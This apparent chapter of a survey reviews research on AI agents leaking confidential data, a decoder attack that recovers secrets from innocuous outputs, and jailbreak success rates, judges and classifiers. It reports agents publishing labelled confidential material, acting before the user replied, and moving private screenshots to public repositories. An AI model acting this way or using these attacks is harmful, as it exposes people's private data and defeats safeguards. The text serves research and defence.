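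These results are dated, and nobody had designed the training data with privacy in mind. Li and colleagues' prediction that larger models would show the same trend has not held up for direct requests. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number and asked for it outright, in five ways and with four different secrets. The models refused all 160 requests. That is only 20 requests per model, so at 95% confidence the disclosure rate for any one of them could still be as high as 14%. In a separate test, the researchers asked two of the models about 350 times each for a Social Security number in their context. Neither ever gave it, which puts the upper limit for those two models below 1%.

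Developers have presumably since trained models on requests of this kind, but they rarely publish the data. Researchers have also fine-tuned models specifically for contextual privacy. Fairoze and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Xiao and others as an example. Benchmarks of commercial models measure the combined effect of all of a developer's training, so they cannot isolate the effect of privacy training.

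### What agents share in ordinary work

In ordinary work, the user makes a legitimate request and the model has to leave out confidential details that don't belong in the answer. This is harder than refusing a direct request for them. The benchmark CIMemories, which Mireshghallah and colleagues published in 2026, tests whether models do this with the personal details that assistants store about their users. One of its tasks is to write an email explaining a worker's productivity to a performance review committee. Fairoze and colleagues reproduce part of Claude Opus 4.6's email, which included the number of a probate court case and the worker's blood pressure. The court case explained some days of leave, but the committee had no obvious use for the blood pressure reading.

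Agents that operate several applications have more chances to make this mistake. AgentCIBench, another benchmark from 2026, tests them on tasks involving email, calendars and to-do lists. Crosley's *Computer-Use Agents Overshare by Default* describes the three kinds of failure the benchmark targets: an agent copies something private that happened to be on the same screen, treats a vague request as permission to share more than the task needs, or sends information to an unsuitable recipient. Even with no attacker involved, most of the 15 agents leaked in more than half of the scenarios, and leakage averaged 67.9%.

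Leakage differed greatly between agents, which the averages don't show. Among agents that scored above 75% for completing tasks, it ranged from 14.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *What frontier agents actually leak*, a page by UKP Lab, the research group behind the benchmark. GPT-5.4 also leaked comparatively little, but mainly because it refused 41.9% of the time. Refusing protects the data but leaves the task undone, so a low leakage rate is hard to interpret without the completion rate.

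Researchers disagree somewhat about whether more capable models leak more. LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026) reports that violation rates reached 51% on CI-Work, a benchmark of 125 simulated workplace tasks in which information passes to managers, staff, peers, other teams and external parties, and that more capable models leaked more. The sensitive material in these tasks is closely related to what the agent needs. LeadDev's example is a private remark in the same chat thread. A model that is better at finding relevant material may well find more of this too. But the gap between 14.0% and 98.3% among capable agents suggests that a capable model need not overshare. Something in how Anthropic built Claude Opus 4.7 made it more careful, most likely its training, although the benchmark cannot confirm that. These models date from earlier in 2026, and newer ones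 may do better.

Government testers also found that agents struggled to complete ordinary tasks without leaking data. The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes (2026) gave three agents 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer support and office work, again without an attacker. They looked for five weaknesses: failing to notice that data is sensitive, misjudging the audience, ignoring a policy, sharing more than necessary, and overstepping access limits. None of the agents was fully correct and fully safe across all the tasks. Twelve tasks are too few to estimate a useful leakage rate, but they are enough to show that agents can leak data without being attacked.

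### Publishing a report from confidential files

Cyberhaven, a company that sells data security software, asked AI agents to prepare and publish a report on six months of product performance. The agents had access to internal documents, some of which carried confidentiality labels, including board materials and customer data. Business Quarter reported in *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) that confidential information became public in 87 of 100 runs. Cyberhaven (2026) had launched a product for securing AI agents on 5 November, and the press covered the experiment later that month.

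The models came from the DeepSeek, Claude, Kimi, Qwen and GPT families, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *資安研究曝 AI Agent 執勤漏洞 近九成測試恐洩露機密* (2026). The three open-weight models disclosed some confidential data in 57 of their 60 runs, and in 16 of those runs they made entire confidential files public. The two closed models, Claude and GPT-6.1, disclosed data in 30 of their 40 runs, a lower but still very high rate of 75%.

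Agents often recognised during the task that the material was confidential and published it anyway, so failure to spot sensitive data does not fully explain the leaks. They had been told to publish a report, but some of its best sources were labelled as not for publication, and in most runs they published material from those sources despite the label. In many cases, the agent had worked a confidential figure or fact into its own text. A safeguard that only stops marked files from leaving the company would have missed those disclosures.

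Asking the user for approval is a common remedy, but it relies on the agent to notice the problem, describe it accurately and wait for an answer. In the experiment, the agent had not raised the confidential material with the user in 69 of the 87 runs with a disclosure, and in 54 runs it published before the user had replied. Software that blocks publication until somebody has approved the actual text would not rely on the agent's judgement in this way.

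The other 18 runs, in which the agent did raise the material, are less informative because Cyberhaven had programmed its simulated user to tell the agent to use its own judgement. Most security officers would have answered "no", and the experiment does not show whether the agents would have obeyed.

Cyberhaven benefits from results that make agents look dangerous, although it left its own product out of the test. The scoring seems sound. An automated judge classified the runs, and human reviewers checked 29 of them. The reviewers confirmed that confidential information had become public in all 29 and agreed with the judge's exact classification in 26. The bigger limitation is that all 100 runs used the same simulated company and the same task, which invited disclosure because the agents had confidential sources and an order to publish. The 87% is therefore a result for this situation, not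 an estimate of how often agents leak at work.

### Accidental leaks by coding agents

Real leaks of this kind have also occurred. In September 2026, the security company Glow reported finding more than 13,000 internal images that coding agents had made public (*PixelLeak*, 2026). The images came from developers at over 300 organisations, including several of the largest American companies.

The cause was a small technical obstacle. Developers had asked agents to attach screenshots to a code change so that colleagues could check how it looked. GitHub, the website where many companies store and review code, lets people attach images through a web browser, but the agents worked from a command line, which had no way to do this. So they put the images in a public repository, where anyone could see them, and linked to them from the private review.

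At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, an agent published images of an internal billing screen that included a utility company's billing records. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents adopted the workaround within about a week and saved it as a standard procedure. They uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings, with descriptions of features weeks or months from release. In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, where a company's security team would not normally look. Automated scanners also missed them because they read text, not pictures.

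Glow reproduced the behaviour with a coding agent running on Claude Opus 5. The agent reasoned carefully about its instructions, noting that the repository was private, that reviewers had to see the images, and that the change should contain only one file. It concluded that hosting the images in a new public repository was the only way to meet those requirements. The task made clear that the information was sensitive and who should receive it, but the agent picked a channel that reached the wrong people, so it got one element of the flow wrong in terms of contextual integrity.

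Glow sells security for the computers that run such agents. It also reports only the leaks it found, not how many agents faced the same obstacle and stopped or asked, so its figures give no failure rate. They do show that the problem extends well beyond simulations.

In another case, a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review read all the environment variables on the computer (settings that often include credentials) and exposed live passwords. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, also describes an assistant that admitted leaking production passwords and access tokens for a personnel system after repeatedly reading entire configuration files across ten sessions. An agent's own account of what it did is weak evidence, but the pattern is similar. The agent needed one setting and loaded everything that might contain it, which put every secret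 in those files into its context.

### Secrets in harmless answers

All of these tests check the words of the output for confidential information. Fairoze and colleagues asked whether a harmless answer can reveal a secret that it doesn't contain. They gave each of the eight models a random number and told it never to reveal the number. They then made ordinary requests, such as for lists of random numbers, which every model accepted. The attacker sees only the text of the answers.

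Before the attack, the attacker queries the same public model many times with secrets they choose. They use the answers to train a decoder, a small language model that learns to guess the secret from the answer. For two-digit secrets, the decoder recovered the whole number every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit secrets, it succeeded in 82% of cases on Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, where random guessing would succeed once in 10,000 tries. For eight-digit secrets, it got 41% of individual digits right on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 10% by chance.

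These results are for the tuned models without added safeguards. They are best cases, because the team reported the combination of requests and decoder that worked best for each model. But the effect is real. When the researchers trained the same decoders with the secrets shuffled, so there was nothing to learn, the decoders' accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of chance.

The 82% figure comes from an adaptive attack, which recovers one digit at a time and uses the digits found so far to choose the next request. Training its decoder took about 200,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.6 and cost about $5,000. After that, attacking a particular deployment takes about four requests, and the attacker can reuse the decoder against any other deployment of that model. The company under attack would see only those few harmless-looking requests.

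#### Suppression

Fairoze and colleagues attribute most of the leakage to what they call suppression: a model avoids writing the number it has to protect, even where writing it would reveal nothing. For a secret of $N$ digits, they define it as

$$S = 1 - \frac{P(\text{secret})}{10^{-N}}$$

where $P(\text{secret})$ is the share of the $N$-digit numbers in the model's answers that match the secret. If the secret appears as often as any other number would by chance, $S$ is 0. If it never appears, $S$ is 1.

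When a model is asked for random numbers, it can reveal a secret number, say 42, by listing it less often than the others. Suppression was 0.63 on Claude Opus 4.6, meaning the secret appeared at about 37% of the chance rate. Each time a number appears, the odds that it is the secret therefore fall to roughly 37% of what they were. One appearance is weak evidence, but the evidence adds up over many numbers.

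Preference tuning is badly placed to correct this. A labeller who sees a list of 20 numbers without 42 has no reason to mark it down, because nothing is wrong with the list. The leak lies in how often the model produces such lists. Complete secrecy would require

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x, s) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x, s')$$

for every answer $y$ and every pair of possible secrets $s$ and $s'$. In words, the model would have to be exactly as likely to give any answer whichever secret it held. This is a much stricter condition than never stating the secret, and the two can conflict. If training penalises every answer that contains the secret, the exact solution for preference tuning makes those answers rarer, and which answers become rarer depends on the secret.

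Several results support suppression as the mechanism. When the context held other numbers of the same length, the decoder recovered the protected number from the leaky models far more often than chance, but did no better than chance on the others. Models that suppressed more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the eight. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the correlation mostly reflects the gap between models that leaked a lot and models that hardly leaked. GPT-5.4 suppressed slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6 but leaked less.

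#### Longer instructions and more leakage

Stricter confidentiality instructions increased leakage on some models. The table shows the share of individual digits that the decoder recovered from two-digit secrets. Random guessing would recover 10%.

| Model | One short sentence | Standard instruction | Long formal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% | 43% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17% | 42% | 62% |
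| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 70% | 68% |

Fairoze and colleagues' explanation is that a more emphatic instruction makes a model avoid the number more strictly, which leaves a clearer gap. The wording hardly mattered for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which avoided the number almost completely regardless.

The team trained the decoder only on answers given under the standard instruction, so unfamiliar wording might explain some of the drop for the short sentence. It would not explain the rise for the long policy, which was just as unfamiliar. The accuracy figures rest on only ten test secrets, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Shortening every confidentiality instruction on this evidence would also be rash, because most people who want a secret will simply ask for it, and the team's direct requests do not show whether a model refuses as reliably with the short instruction as with the long policy.

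#### The effect of training and the two resistant models

To see where the leakage comes from, the team compared four training stages of OLMo-3-32B-Think, an open model whose developers published the intermediate versions. They measured, in bits, how uncertain the decoder remained about a two-digit secret. A decoder that learns nothing has 6.64 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to 100 equally likely values. The uncertainty was 2.91 bits for the model straight from pretraining, equivalent to between seven and eight values, and 1.37 bits after all the training, equivalent to between two and three.

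The base model already leaked. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of the increase in leakage, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for most of the rest. DPO, the only stage that learned from preference comparisons, made no measurable difference. The stages that increased leakage may have done so by making the model better at following instructions, including the instruction to avoid the secret. These results come from one model, and none of its training stages was aimed at confidentiality.

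Two of the eight commercial models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, resisted the attack except when secrets were very short. The decoder recovered 99% of one-digit secrets from Grok 4.1 Fast and 37% from GPT-5.4 nano. No amount of training data helped it with two-digit secrets, and it never beat chance on either model for secrets of four or more digits. Both models hardly suppressed the secret, so their answers were nearly the same whatever the secret was.

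Both are cheaper, lighter models in their families, which fits Fairoze and colleagues' view that capability increases leakage. Their statistical evidence, which they call suggestive, is weak. It is a correlation across eight models between a public ranking and how varied the models' numbers were, and it loses significance if either of two particular models is removed.

#### Beyond lists of numbers

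Because most organisations do not ask their assistants for random numbers, the team also tested 178 requests from real conversations. They gave the models a one-digit secret and deleted every digit from the answers before decoding them. A decoder that compared the general meaning of Claude Opus 4.6's remaining text recovered the secret 61% of the time, against 10% by chance. All six models in this test leaked some information about the secret through the length, style or content of their answers. A filter that removes the secret from the output would not have prevented these leaks, because the decoder used text from which every digit had already been deleted.

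They then applied the method to CIMemories, with 15 details from one user's profile and Claude Opus 4.6 as the target. The decoder was used to predict from a routine email whether a given detail had been in the model's context. It flagged 64% of the details that were there, but also 32% of those that were not. A conventional judge, a language model that looks for the detail in the text, flagged 8% of the details that were there and 2% of those that were not. When the decoder was set to the same 2% false-alarm rate, it flagged 14% of the details that were there. In one case, it detected that the context had included the titles of two books on adoption the user had read, although the email mentioned neither. This is a modest signal about one invented person, and it reveals at most that a detail was present, though that might still be useful to an employer who wanted to know whether somebody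 was pregnant.

The attack assumes that the attacker knows or can guess which model the organisation uses, and can send it requests or at least read enough of its answers. For the number tests, the attacker also needs to know how long the secret is. The secret has to come from a limited set of values, and the instructions have to single it out for protection, because a general request to be discreet gives the model nothing specific to avoid.

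The attack also works less well on some models when the secret sits among other realistic data. When the team moved a two-digit secret from an explicit instruction into a personal file full of other numbers, recovery fell from 38% to 3% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 49% to 1%, the chance rate, on GPT-5.4. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, it stayed between 54% and 60%. Planted instructions remove many of these obstacles, and the team used them to extract complete Social Security numbers from two agents.

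For most organisations, an employee's assistant that puts a blood pressure reading in an email is a more pressing worry than a trained decoder. The decoder matters most when a secret is short, valuable and permanently in the context, such as an account PIN. For such secrets, Fairoze and colleagues suggest training a model to write the protected number exactly as often as any other. They do not know how to extend this to ordinary text, because nobody can list all the phrases whose probability would have to stay the same.

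## Hostile users: how often jailbreaks succeed

The decoder attack works even though the model never breaks a rule it has learned. Most hostile users instead ask directly for something the model should refuse, then rework the request until it complies. Published success rates for these jailbreaks range from 0.04% of attempts to 100% of the systems tested. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers count.

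### What counts as a jailbreak

A model that answers an alarming question in full has not necessarily been jailbroken, because developers want some of these questions answered. For example, they want a model to give the textbook account of how a famous piece of ransomware spread. Anthropic lists questions about historical vulnerabilities and the reverse engineering of malware among the benign uses of its model Claude Fable 5.

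Researchers who run thousands of jailbreak attempts usually have another language model judge the answers, and these judges make mistakes. They may count an answer as a success when it opens by agreeing but contains nothing useful, or miss one that opens with a refusal and then supplies the material anyway. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, read a sample of successful attacks by hand and found that roughly a fifth of the answers opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing. Most of those answers still gave the attacker what they asked for.

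People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. A user who overcomes the model's trained refusal has jailbroken it, even if a filter outside the model then blocks the text, but developers often use the word only for attacks that defeat both.

### From role-play to automated search

Users wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, asking a chatbot to play a character without rules or putting the request inside a story. In 2023, Zou and colleagues automated the process in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program used the internal calculations of open models to search for strings of text that made a compliant answer more likely. The same strings often worked on commercial chatbots whose internals the researchers could not see. Safety training did little to stop these attacks at the time. Cybersecurity Dive reported in May 2024 that the UK's AI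 Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) had found every model it tested "highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks".

Many open models are still vulnerable to old jailbreak methods. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 56 jailbreak techniques on 32 open models released between September 2023 and December 2025. Role-play and the method from Zou and colleagues were still among the most effective. The leading closed models have become much harder to jailbreak with any fixed technique, so attackers now use a language model to write each attempt and revise it after a refusal.

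More elaborate jailbreaks used to give attackers worse answers, but this drawback is disappearing. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* covers 28 jailbreaks on Claude models. The small Haiku 4.5 lost about a third of its performance on average, but the most advanced jailbreaks barely reduced the performance of the most capable models.

### Attempts, judges and safeguards

An attack success rate looks like a property of a model, but it also depends on choices by the tester. Suppose a tester takes $N$ harmful requests, makes $k$ attempts at each, and uses a judge $J$ that gives 1 to a harmful answer and 0 to any other. If $y_{ij}$ is the answer to attempt $j$ at request $x_i$, the rate is

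$$\mathrm{ASR}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\max_{j \le k}\, J(x_i, y_{ij})$$

This is the share of requests for which at least one of the $k$ answers counts as harmful. More attempts can raise this share but cannot lower it. Ahmed and colleagues needed 258 attempts to jailbreak Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a test limited to 100 attempts would have missed that jailbreak.

The choice of judge affects the measured success rate as much. When Franco had five judge models rate the same answers, the share rated harmful ranged from 20.0% to 66.5% depending on the judge. The success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 is 10.39% if one of the five votes is enough, 5.76% if four judges must agree, and 1.37% if all five must. An earlier version of the study, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), used a majority vote of three judges, one of which agreed with nearly everything put to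 it. In that version, the strongest attack succeeded against Opus 4.8 on at least 11% of requests. With the new panel, the same attack succeeds on 8.52%.

Jailbreak success rates also depend on which safeguards are running. A rate measured on the tuned model alone overstates how often attacks would succeed against the product, where other safeguards block some of them. Because of those safeguards, a rate measured on the product provides little information about the tuning. Two published rates are comparable only if the attempts, the judge and the safeguards all match, and they rarely do.

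### Automated attacks on three Claude models

Franco, who heads a security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, has published one of the largest recent jailbreak tests. It used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including hate speech, cybersecurity and child safety, against three Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1. Open models with their refusals removed wrote the attacks, with no human expert involved. A fast automatic scorer flagged possible successes during each attack, and five judges, each from a different company, then reviewed the flagged answers. An attack counted as a success only if at least four judges called the answer harmful.

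The attacks fell into four families. Tree search explores many versions of a request and develops the promising ones. Iterative rewriting revises a request after each refusal. Persuasion recasts the request once, for example by appealing to authority, and doesn't adapt to the reply. Fixed disguises encode the request, split it up or put it in a standard template.

| Attack family | Most prompts per attempt | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
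|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | about 24 | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative rewriting | 96 | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Persuasion | 1 | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 1 | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| Tree search and persuasion combined | | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Only the last row compares all three models on the same set of attacks. The iterative rewriting runs were incomplete, covering about half of the requests.

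Fixed disguises now rarely work, which is a real achievement of safety training if no filter was responsible. But the table makes the gap between them and tree search look larger than it is, because one "attempt" at tree search can involve about two dozen prompts. Franco tried six disguises on every request and had 80 successes against Opus 4.8, so at least one disguise worked on up to 1.0% of the requests. The 8.52% rate for tree search is about eight times that, whereas the rates in the table differ by a factor of about fifty.

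More than half of the successful adaptive tree-search attacks on each Fable model succeeded at the first of three steps, so a limit on long conversations would not have stopped those.

#### Why the newer model did worse

Jailbreaks succeeded three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, partly because Fable 5.1 answered more often. Fable 5 returned an empty reply, which cannot be harmful, to almost half of the attempts.

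| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that drew any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree-search success among answered attempts | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion success among answered attempts | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5 resisted tree search better than Opus 4.8 mostly because it left more attempts unanswered. When it did answer, tree search succeeded about as often as it did against Opus 4.8. Under persuasion attacks, however, Fable 5.1 was jailbroken about 14 times as often as Fable 5, even when counting only answered attempts.

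Franco acknowledges a flaw in the comparison. By the time Fable 5.1 came out, he had replaced the model that wrote the attacks with a newer one, and a better attacker would make any target look weaker. He argues that this cannot explain the whole gap, because a better attacker should have helped about equally with every kind of attack, and tree search gained little. That argument is not very strong, because tree search gets many tries and can make up for poor writing, whereas persuasion gets one try and depends entirely on how well the attacker writes. His other evidence is better. The two attackers are similar in size and come from the same family, and tree search on child-safety requests succeeded about half as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5 (5.49%, down from 10.17%), which a stronger attacker would not cause. The old attacker was also capable of persuasion, having succeeded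 in 3.00% of its persuasion attempts against Opus 4.8.

Fable 5.1 is probably easier to persuade than Fable 5, but the factor of 14 is unreliable. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done this.

Success rates also varied widely by topic. Jailbreaks against Fable 5.1 succeeded in 45.6% of attempts on psychological manipulation and 31.7% on white-collar crime, but in only 1.17% on cybersecurity. Safety training for a new release can fix one weakness while introducing another, so an organisation that tested one version cannot assume that the result holds for the next.

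#### Which safeguards were active

These figures may reflect separate safeguards as well as the tuned models themselves. Franco writes that he did not model production safeguards such as output filters and monitoring, but he reached the models through a hosted service, and Anthropic supplies Fable 5 with separate classifiers that block some requests. He treats the empty replies as refusals by the model, although a trained refusal usually contains words and an empty reply could equally come from a filter.

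Cybersecurity filters can explain at most about 9 of the 44 percentage points, because only about 730 of the 7,826 requests concerned cybersecurity. They might explain why jailbreaks in that category succeeded 0.28% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 9.24% against Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own products, requests that Fable 5's classifiers block go to Opus 4.8. If that had happened here, Fable 5's cybersecurity rate would probably be closer to Opus 4.8's. The safest reading is that Franco tested the tuned models together with an unknown part of their safeguards, and that the difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 does not show how much the tuning improved.

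#### Privacy questions

All three models did well on privacy. Of about 1,000 attempts on each, 30 succeeded against Opus 4.8, 6 against Fable 5 and 11 against Fable 5.1. The requests involved things like doxxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them), surveillance and leaking personal data.

These results are not evidence that the models keep real data safe, because the test only measures whether judges consider a model's answer to a request harmful. It doesn't check whether the model reveals a salary from a payroll file in its context, or whether an address in the answer belongs to a real person. An invented address could therefore count as a successful attack, and the test doesn't cover cases where a model includes a real address in a polite summary.

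### Classifiers around the model

Developers reply that their products should not be judged by the tuned model alone. For the most dangerous uses, they add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes OpenAI's version. A fast classifier first flags conversations that touch on biology or cybersecurity, then a second model that can reason about the safety policy examines them and blocks high-risk answers. For some higher-risk uses, further classifiers monitor the main model's internal activity while it writes and can pause the answer before the user sees the rest.

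Anthropic set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this as a safety margin, because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material that poses little danger. The blocking also makes the model less useful to legitimate users. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the model's score on a graduate-level science test fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when blocked questions counted as wrong.

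Anthropic also proposed a scale for how serious a jailbreak is, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and it adds up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
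- how easily others could find it

If the first score is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores. The same answer can therefore be critical one year and trivial a few years later, once ordinary tools can do as much. This is a sensible way to rank threats to the public but a poor guide for a company worried about its own files, because a jailbreak that extracts one customer's contract gives a hacker no new capability. Anthropic also states that it does not intend to stop users from extracting Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives the model, so these classifiers don't protect confidential material in those instructions.

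### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Within days, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got round its restrictions by using several AI agents together, and published answers on topics including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), someone had bypassed the guardrails.

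Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that the company found some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information available in public sources. Anthropic also argued that the separate classifiers still apply when a user gets past a model's refusals. Pliny seems to have overcome the trained refusals, at least on some topics, and Anthropic acknowledged that coaxing a model past its refusals is a well-known limitation of nearly all large language models. Its defence of Fable 5 rested on the classifiers and the low value of the answers, not on the tuning.

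A second case did concern the classifiers. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and in one instance it wrote code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic links the order to the Amazon report, while 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* attributes it to Pliny. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code, so the bypass gave attackers little. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. That figure does not measure how well the classifier would block new techniques.

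Evidence from bug hunters favours Anthropic on the narrower question of universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. Its bug bounty before the launch ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing one, and the company knew of none by 30 June. 0DIN, a firm that buys jailbreaks from researchers, counted 130 working jailbreaks for Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum because the suspension cut testing short.

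The best outside comparison is *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), in which the non-profit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four developers' models with their safeguards. It estimated what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. FAR.AI found none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would likely cost more than $14,000. The estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was under $300. For Grok 4.5, it was $58 across all the fields tested and $24 in cybersecurity alone. These estimates assume little effort by the attacker, and skilled attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models. The estimates also exclude attacks that work on only a single request, which may be enough to steal one company's data.

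### What tuning and classifiers each achieved at OpenAI

OpenAI publishes results for its models tested without their outer safeguards, which makes the effect of tuning easier to see. The table, taken from the GPT-6 Astra system card, shows the share of jailbreak prompts that each tuned model refused. Attacker models wrote the prompts in advance, and each prompt was a single attempt.

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
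|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 85.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 81.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 90.5% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 79.8% | 91.5% |

OpenAI trained the GPT-6 models against automated attackers, and they resist jailbreaks far better than earlier GPT models. The comparison somewhat overstates the gain, because the attackers had designed the prompts to beat those earlier models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, so the improvement is not just a matter of recognising familiar attacks. About one cybersecurity prompt in twelve still worked on GPT-6 Astra, even though the attacker had not revised it. Astra also did better than earlier models in a separate test, where attackers could adapt over several turns and a model passed only if it resisted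 every attempt the attacker was allowed.

The tuned GPT-5.6 Sol model alone refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, but with its safeguards, including classifiers, it withstood every attack in FAR.AI's test. The two tests used different prompts and standards of success, so the difference between their results doesn't measure how much the safeguards added. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that most of the protection in July came from the safeguards rather than the tuned model.

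Human experts with enough time still get through both layers. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the red team he leads at the UK's AI Security Institute had broken every system it tested, taking about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. An outsider might need longer, because in earlier joint work OpenAI had given the institute access to the reasoning of its safety monitors and let it switch off some safeguards during testing.

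OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that got GPT-6 Astra to help develop exploits with its safeguards on, and the company added protections against them. Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, which require that a jailbreak benefit the attacker and leave the model capable.

The clearest evidence of how much each of the two layers contributes comes from a test of the successor model, released in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared versions with the same underlying model but different safeguards, using requests for help in evading the screening of dangerous biological material. An early version rarely refused with the classifiers off, while every version with full production safeguards refused every request. Nearly all of that early version's protection therefore came from the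 classifiers, although GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests without them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test even with the classifiers off.

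## Why safety training gives way under pressure

OpenAI's GPT-6 models resist jailbreaks far better than their predecessors, so better training can remove much of the vulnerability. Whether it can remove the rest depends on why jailbreaks work. Several researchers point to faults in the training, which developers could in principle correct. There are also mathematical arguments that some prompt will always succeed, however good the training is.

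### Competing objectives

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argue in *Jailbroken* that attackers can set a model's safety training against its pretraining and instruction-following training, a failure they call competing objectives. The attacker writes a prompt that the model can't refuse without going against its other training, for example by ignoring a harmless-looking instruction about style.

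The exact solution for preference tuning shows how this could happen, because the tuned model's odds of giving an answer still depend on the odds before tuning. In the salary example with $\beta = 0.5$, tuning divided the 3-to-1 odds of disclosure by about 3,000. If a cleverly worded request raises the starting odds to 3,000 to 1 and the reward gap stays the same, the tuned model discloses the salary about half the time. Wei and colleagues likewise trace the problem to the training objective, which includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, rather than to the size of the model or its dataset.

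The researchers tested the idea on 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' own safety tests. For each of two attacks, they wrote a control that kept the attack's form but removed the conflict. Against GPT-4, an attack that forbade the usual wording of refusals succeeded on 8 requests and its control on none. An attack that steered how the reply began succeeded on 7 and its control on 2, a difference that could be due to chance. This second attack never succeeded against Claude v1.3. Both models date from 2023, and the evidence for the mechanism is indirect because the researchers could not see how the developers had trained them.

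### Inputs that safety training did not cover

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training. A model may therefore answer a harmful request written in a form that it can read but that never appeared in its safety training. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation.

In one test, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of harmful requests written in a common text encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, but 91% of its replies were unclear or off the subject because it could not follow encoded instructions. The more capable model was more vulnerable to this attack because it could understand the requests.

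Combining attacks can take a model further from its safety training. Against Claude v1.3, three attacks succeeded on 0%, 16% and 38% of the requests separately, and on 66% when combined. Even with no overlap, the separate attacks would have succeeded on only 54%, so some requests must have needed the combination. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on the same hypothesis, that techniques a model resists one at a time may work together.

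Training against one type of attack does not necessarily help with others. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack in the study, and even refused a harmless request presented the same way. But for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the other attacks worked.

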